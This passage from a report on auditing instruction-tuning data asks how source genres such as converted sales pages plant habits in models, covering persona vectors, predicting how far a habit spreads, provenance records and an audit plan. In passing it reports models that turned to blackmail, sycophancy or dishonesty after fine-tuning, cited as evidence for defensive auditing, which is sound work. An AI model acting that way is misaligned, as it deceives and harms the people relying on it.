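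A random 1% of a dataset gave predictions similar to those from the whole. Screening could therefore take little compute when an attitude appears in most of the data, as a preference for buying might in a large set of converted sales pages. A small sample is less reliable for detecting rare influences. In Google DeepMind's experiment, adding 89 responses to roughly 10,000 others increased blackmail. A 1% sample of that mixture would have about a 40% chance of containing none of the 89.

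Refusals complicate these results. For some values, the sample answers that favoured the value most strongly were refusals. For example, a model could show respect for intellectual property by declining to copy a text. A model that refused more often would therefore seem to have changed many of its values at once. The researchers wrote a second test that avoided refusals, but the safety-related values still tended to move together. Some of the successful predictions may have captured only a general shift towards or away from caution.

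The method also can't predict how large a change will be. For example, it didn't predict how openly misaligned some models would become after training on harmful advice. The researchers called their results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive" and suspected that their approximations were too simple.

For source genres, the method is more useful for deciding what to test than for approving a dataset. If converted sales pages match a direction for profit or persuasion much more closely than encyclopedia pages on the same topics do, the developer has good reason to train a small model on them and check its recommendations. A low match would be weak evidence that the pages are harmless.

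### Persona vectors

The activation method for SFT borrows from work on persona vectors by Chen and colleagues (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. Researchers start with a description of the trait in plain words, use it to make the model show the trait, and compare the resulting activity with activity when the trait is absent:

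persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

According to Maiya and colleagues' summary of the work, persona vectors can be used to monitor a trait, including during fine-tuning, and to strengthen or weaken it. A program monitors the trait by calculating how far the model's activity lies along the vector, and steers it by adding or subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model writes.

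A developer could use a vector for "promotional" to compare source genres before training. In this invented example, the model first reads the converted answers and then its own answers to the same requests. The table gives the average position of each set of answers along the vector.

| Source genre | Converted answers | Model's own answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pages | 2.6 | 1.1 | +1.5 |
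| Forum threads | 1.4 | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

The sales pages would push the model furthest towards promotion. But the vector might mostly reflect enthusiasm, depending on the answers used to build it. A calm recommendation to buy a new phone could then score low, while an excited list of tips for saving the old battery scored high. The developer could check for this by scoring a few answers like these.

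### How well can people and models foresee side effects?

A simpler approach is to read the data and predict its effects. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets that had side effects outside their subject and asked them to predict a behaviour each dataset would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, though larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

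So human review of a dataset is a weak safeguard on its own, and a strong model is worth using as a second reviewer. But the 86% doesn't mean a model would find 86% of all side effects, because real side effects may be behaviours that nobody thinks to ask about.

False alarms would also be common. Suppose a developer asks about 50 possible behaviours, a dataset causes two of them, and the model is right 86% of the time about each one. It will probably identify both but also wrongly flag about seven of the other 48. Testing nine behaviours is feasible, but a single warning isn't enough reason to reject a dataset.

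### How far will a habit spread?

Once a small model has trained on the data, its behaviour on the training topics can help predict its behaviour elsewhere. In their study of flattery and unsafe advice, Mukherjee and colleagues trained each of their five models with many different settings. They then compared how often a model showed the behaviour on the training subject (p_in) and on a new one (p_out). The two rates followed a simple relationship:

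Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour increases on the new subject as the model learns it on the original one, and α sets the starting level.

Suppose earlier tests of phone and loan advice gave α = −1 and β = 0.5. If a new model makes unwanted recommendations in 50% of its answers about phones, the predicted rate for loans is 16%. If the phone rate is 84%, the predicted loan rate is 31%.

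For most pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models closely. A line based on four models explained a median of 94% of the variation in the fifth model's sycophancy and 67% of the variation in its unsafe answers. Some models departed from the pattern. For example, when the training answers were about extreme sports and the test was about medicine, Olmo 3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer should therefore check the line on the model it plans to release.

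These experiments used answers that openly showed the unwanted behaviour, and they didn't vary the source genre. Habits from converted documents may be fainter and less consistent. The line also requires a trained model and a known behaviour, so it can be used to estimate how far a known problem will spread but not to find a new one.

### Recording the source of every example

Most other remedies depend on keeping a record of how each training example was produced, although the record itself doesn't change what the model learns. If a pipeline saves only the finished questions and answers, a developer who finds too many purchase recommendations may not be able to tell whether they came from sales pages, a conversion prompt or the rewriting model.

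| Record for each example | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source page, genre and topic | Compare genres on the same topics |
| Conversion method and full prompt | Find habits that came from an instruction |
| Rewriting model and version | Compare the same sources rewritten by another model |
| Filter scores | See which registers the filters favoured |
| Main recommendation or stance | Find one-sided advice, whatever its tone |

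The best evidence for this practice is indirect. Jiang and colleagues could trace the phrase "I hope it is correct" to a formatting instruction because they were able to examine the training data and how it was made. Similarly, Anthropic could remove the business training from Opus 4.8 because it knew which part of the training had contributed to the dishonesty.

### Rebalancing genres

Changing the mix of sources is the most obvious way to reduce a genre's influence, but genre labels are a crude guide to content. If a developer cut sales pages from 30% of the data to 10% and replaced them with forum threads whose users also recommend the latest phones, the advice would stay the same even though the mix of genres looked healthier.

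The evidence is stronger for balancing what the answers recommend. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a second round of SFT on roughly balanced answers brought partisan models close to an even split. In the study of Olmo's values, fine-tuning on only the "safer" half of WildChat made the model more cautious than fine-tuning on the whole collection, even though the half contained fewer examples. Both results suggest that opposing examples limit each other's effects.

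Google DeepMind's experiment supports replacing individual suspicious answers rather than deleting them. Replacement could also preserve useful knowledge that deletion would remove. Opus 4.8's losses to scammers suggest that deletion can do substantial harm.

### Changing the rewriting model

Switching to a different rewriting model can remove habits that came from the old one, such as Gemini's date confusion, but some habits don't depend on which model does the rewriting. The new model may also introduce bad habits of its own.

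Changing the rewriting model is most useful as a diagnostic test. A developer can have two unrelated models convert the same 1,000 sales pages and compare the answers. If only one set is full of recommendations to buy, the model that wrote it is the likely cause. If both are, the developer should look more closely at the source pages or the conversion prompt.

Changing the prompt might then work better than changing the model. A rewriting model told to "stay close to the text" omits whatever a sales page left out. The developer could instead ask it to mention important drawbacks and consider whether the user needs to buy anything. This seems sensible but is largely untested, and it could introduce errors if the model has to supply the drawbacks from its own knowledge.

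### Character training afterwards

Developers can also try to give the assistant a chosen character after its other training. Maiya and colleagues tested this on three existing assistants with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They created 11 personas, including humorous, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. Their method, Open Character Training, has three stages:

1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements about the character. One for the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease".
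2. A teacher model answers requests while following the constitution, and the student answers the same requests without it. DPO then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers.
3. The student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. SFT on these texts reinforces the character.

The trained personas were fairly robust. When told to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the trained models generally kept their persona better than models given only a system prompt or activation steering. In another test, the original assistant gave an ordinary first answer, and the trained model continued after the user wrote "Tell me more". A classifier then tried to identify the intended persona, with an F1 score of 0.66–0.84 for models that had completed only the DPO stage and 0.86–0.95 for those that had completed all three training stages.

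Character training also made different models more alike. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. Such training might reduce differences in manner that models picked up from their source genres.

It is less clear that character training would correct their advice. Maiya and colleagues say the method changes an assistant's manner more than the content of its answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of one model all declined to help, each in its own voice. Similarly, an assistant that had learned to recommend new phones might keep recommending them in a gentler tone, which could make the habit harder to notice. Maiya and colleagues did not test whether their method removes an unwanted habit that a model has already learned.

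The method has other limits. All the models were small, and the results relied heavily on automatic judges and classifiers. The researchers report that the personas did little harm to general abilities unless they were designed to mislead. But Qwen 2.5 7B's score on a truthfulness test fell from 54.7% to 47.9% after it was trained to be candid and ethical, and to 47.4% when it was trained to be loving instead. The teacher can also pass on habits that aren't in the constitution.

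De la Fuente and Conmy found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning could undo most of an earlier improvement in behaviour. Character training should therefore come late, and developers should repeat their tests after any further fine-tuning.

### Limiting which layers learn

Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe habits can also be contained by updating only three neighbouring layers of a network at a time. When they trained the last three layers, the model still learned the behaviour on the original subject, but the behaviour generally spread less to other subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mostly by weakening the original learning too.

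This method might suit a company that wants to fine-tune an assistant for one narrow job, such as writing advertisements. But sycophancy spread just as readily whether the researchers trained the first three layers or the last three, and nobody knows whether a habit of recommending purchases would spread the same way. The method is also a poor fit for general instruction data, which developers want to influence answers on every subject.

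### A practical audit

A developer could combine these methods in eight steps:

1. Build an inventory of the instruction data, with the number of tokens for each combination of genre, topic and conversion method. Look for topics that depend on a single genre, such as phone advice that comes almost entirely from sales pages.
2. Have people and a strong language model read samples from each genre and list the habits a model might learn. Sample rare genres separately so that they aren't lost in the mixture.
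3. Compare the converted answers with answers the rewriting model wrote without a source. Measure register, stance and recommendations separately, and use persona vectors to look for other differences.
4. Choose the tests and the largest acceptable changes before training. For example, the limit might be a rise of 5 percentage points in unprompted purchase recommendations.
5. Fine-tune several small models on the planned data, and several more with the suspect genre's answers replaced. Test both groups on topics inside and outside the training data.
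6. If the replacement reduces the problem, use it in the full dataset. Check that the model hasn't lost useful skills, including resistance to scams and manipulation.
7. Train the full model and repeat the tests after SFT, preference optimisation and any character training. The final tests should use the system prompt and tools that users will have.
8. Release the model only if the results, including their margins of error, stay within the limits from step 4. Otherwise, replace more of the answers and test again. After release, keep monitoring for habits that the tests missed, and keep the data records so that someone can trace them.

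A small team may not be able to afford all of this. The inventory, the sample reading and a direct test of the finished model cost the least, and together they would catch many obvious problems. The extra training runs in step 5 are worth the money when a genre supplies most of the data on a subject where biased advice could do serious harm, such as loans or medicine.
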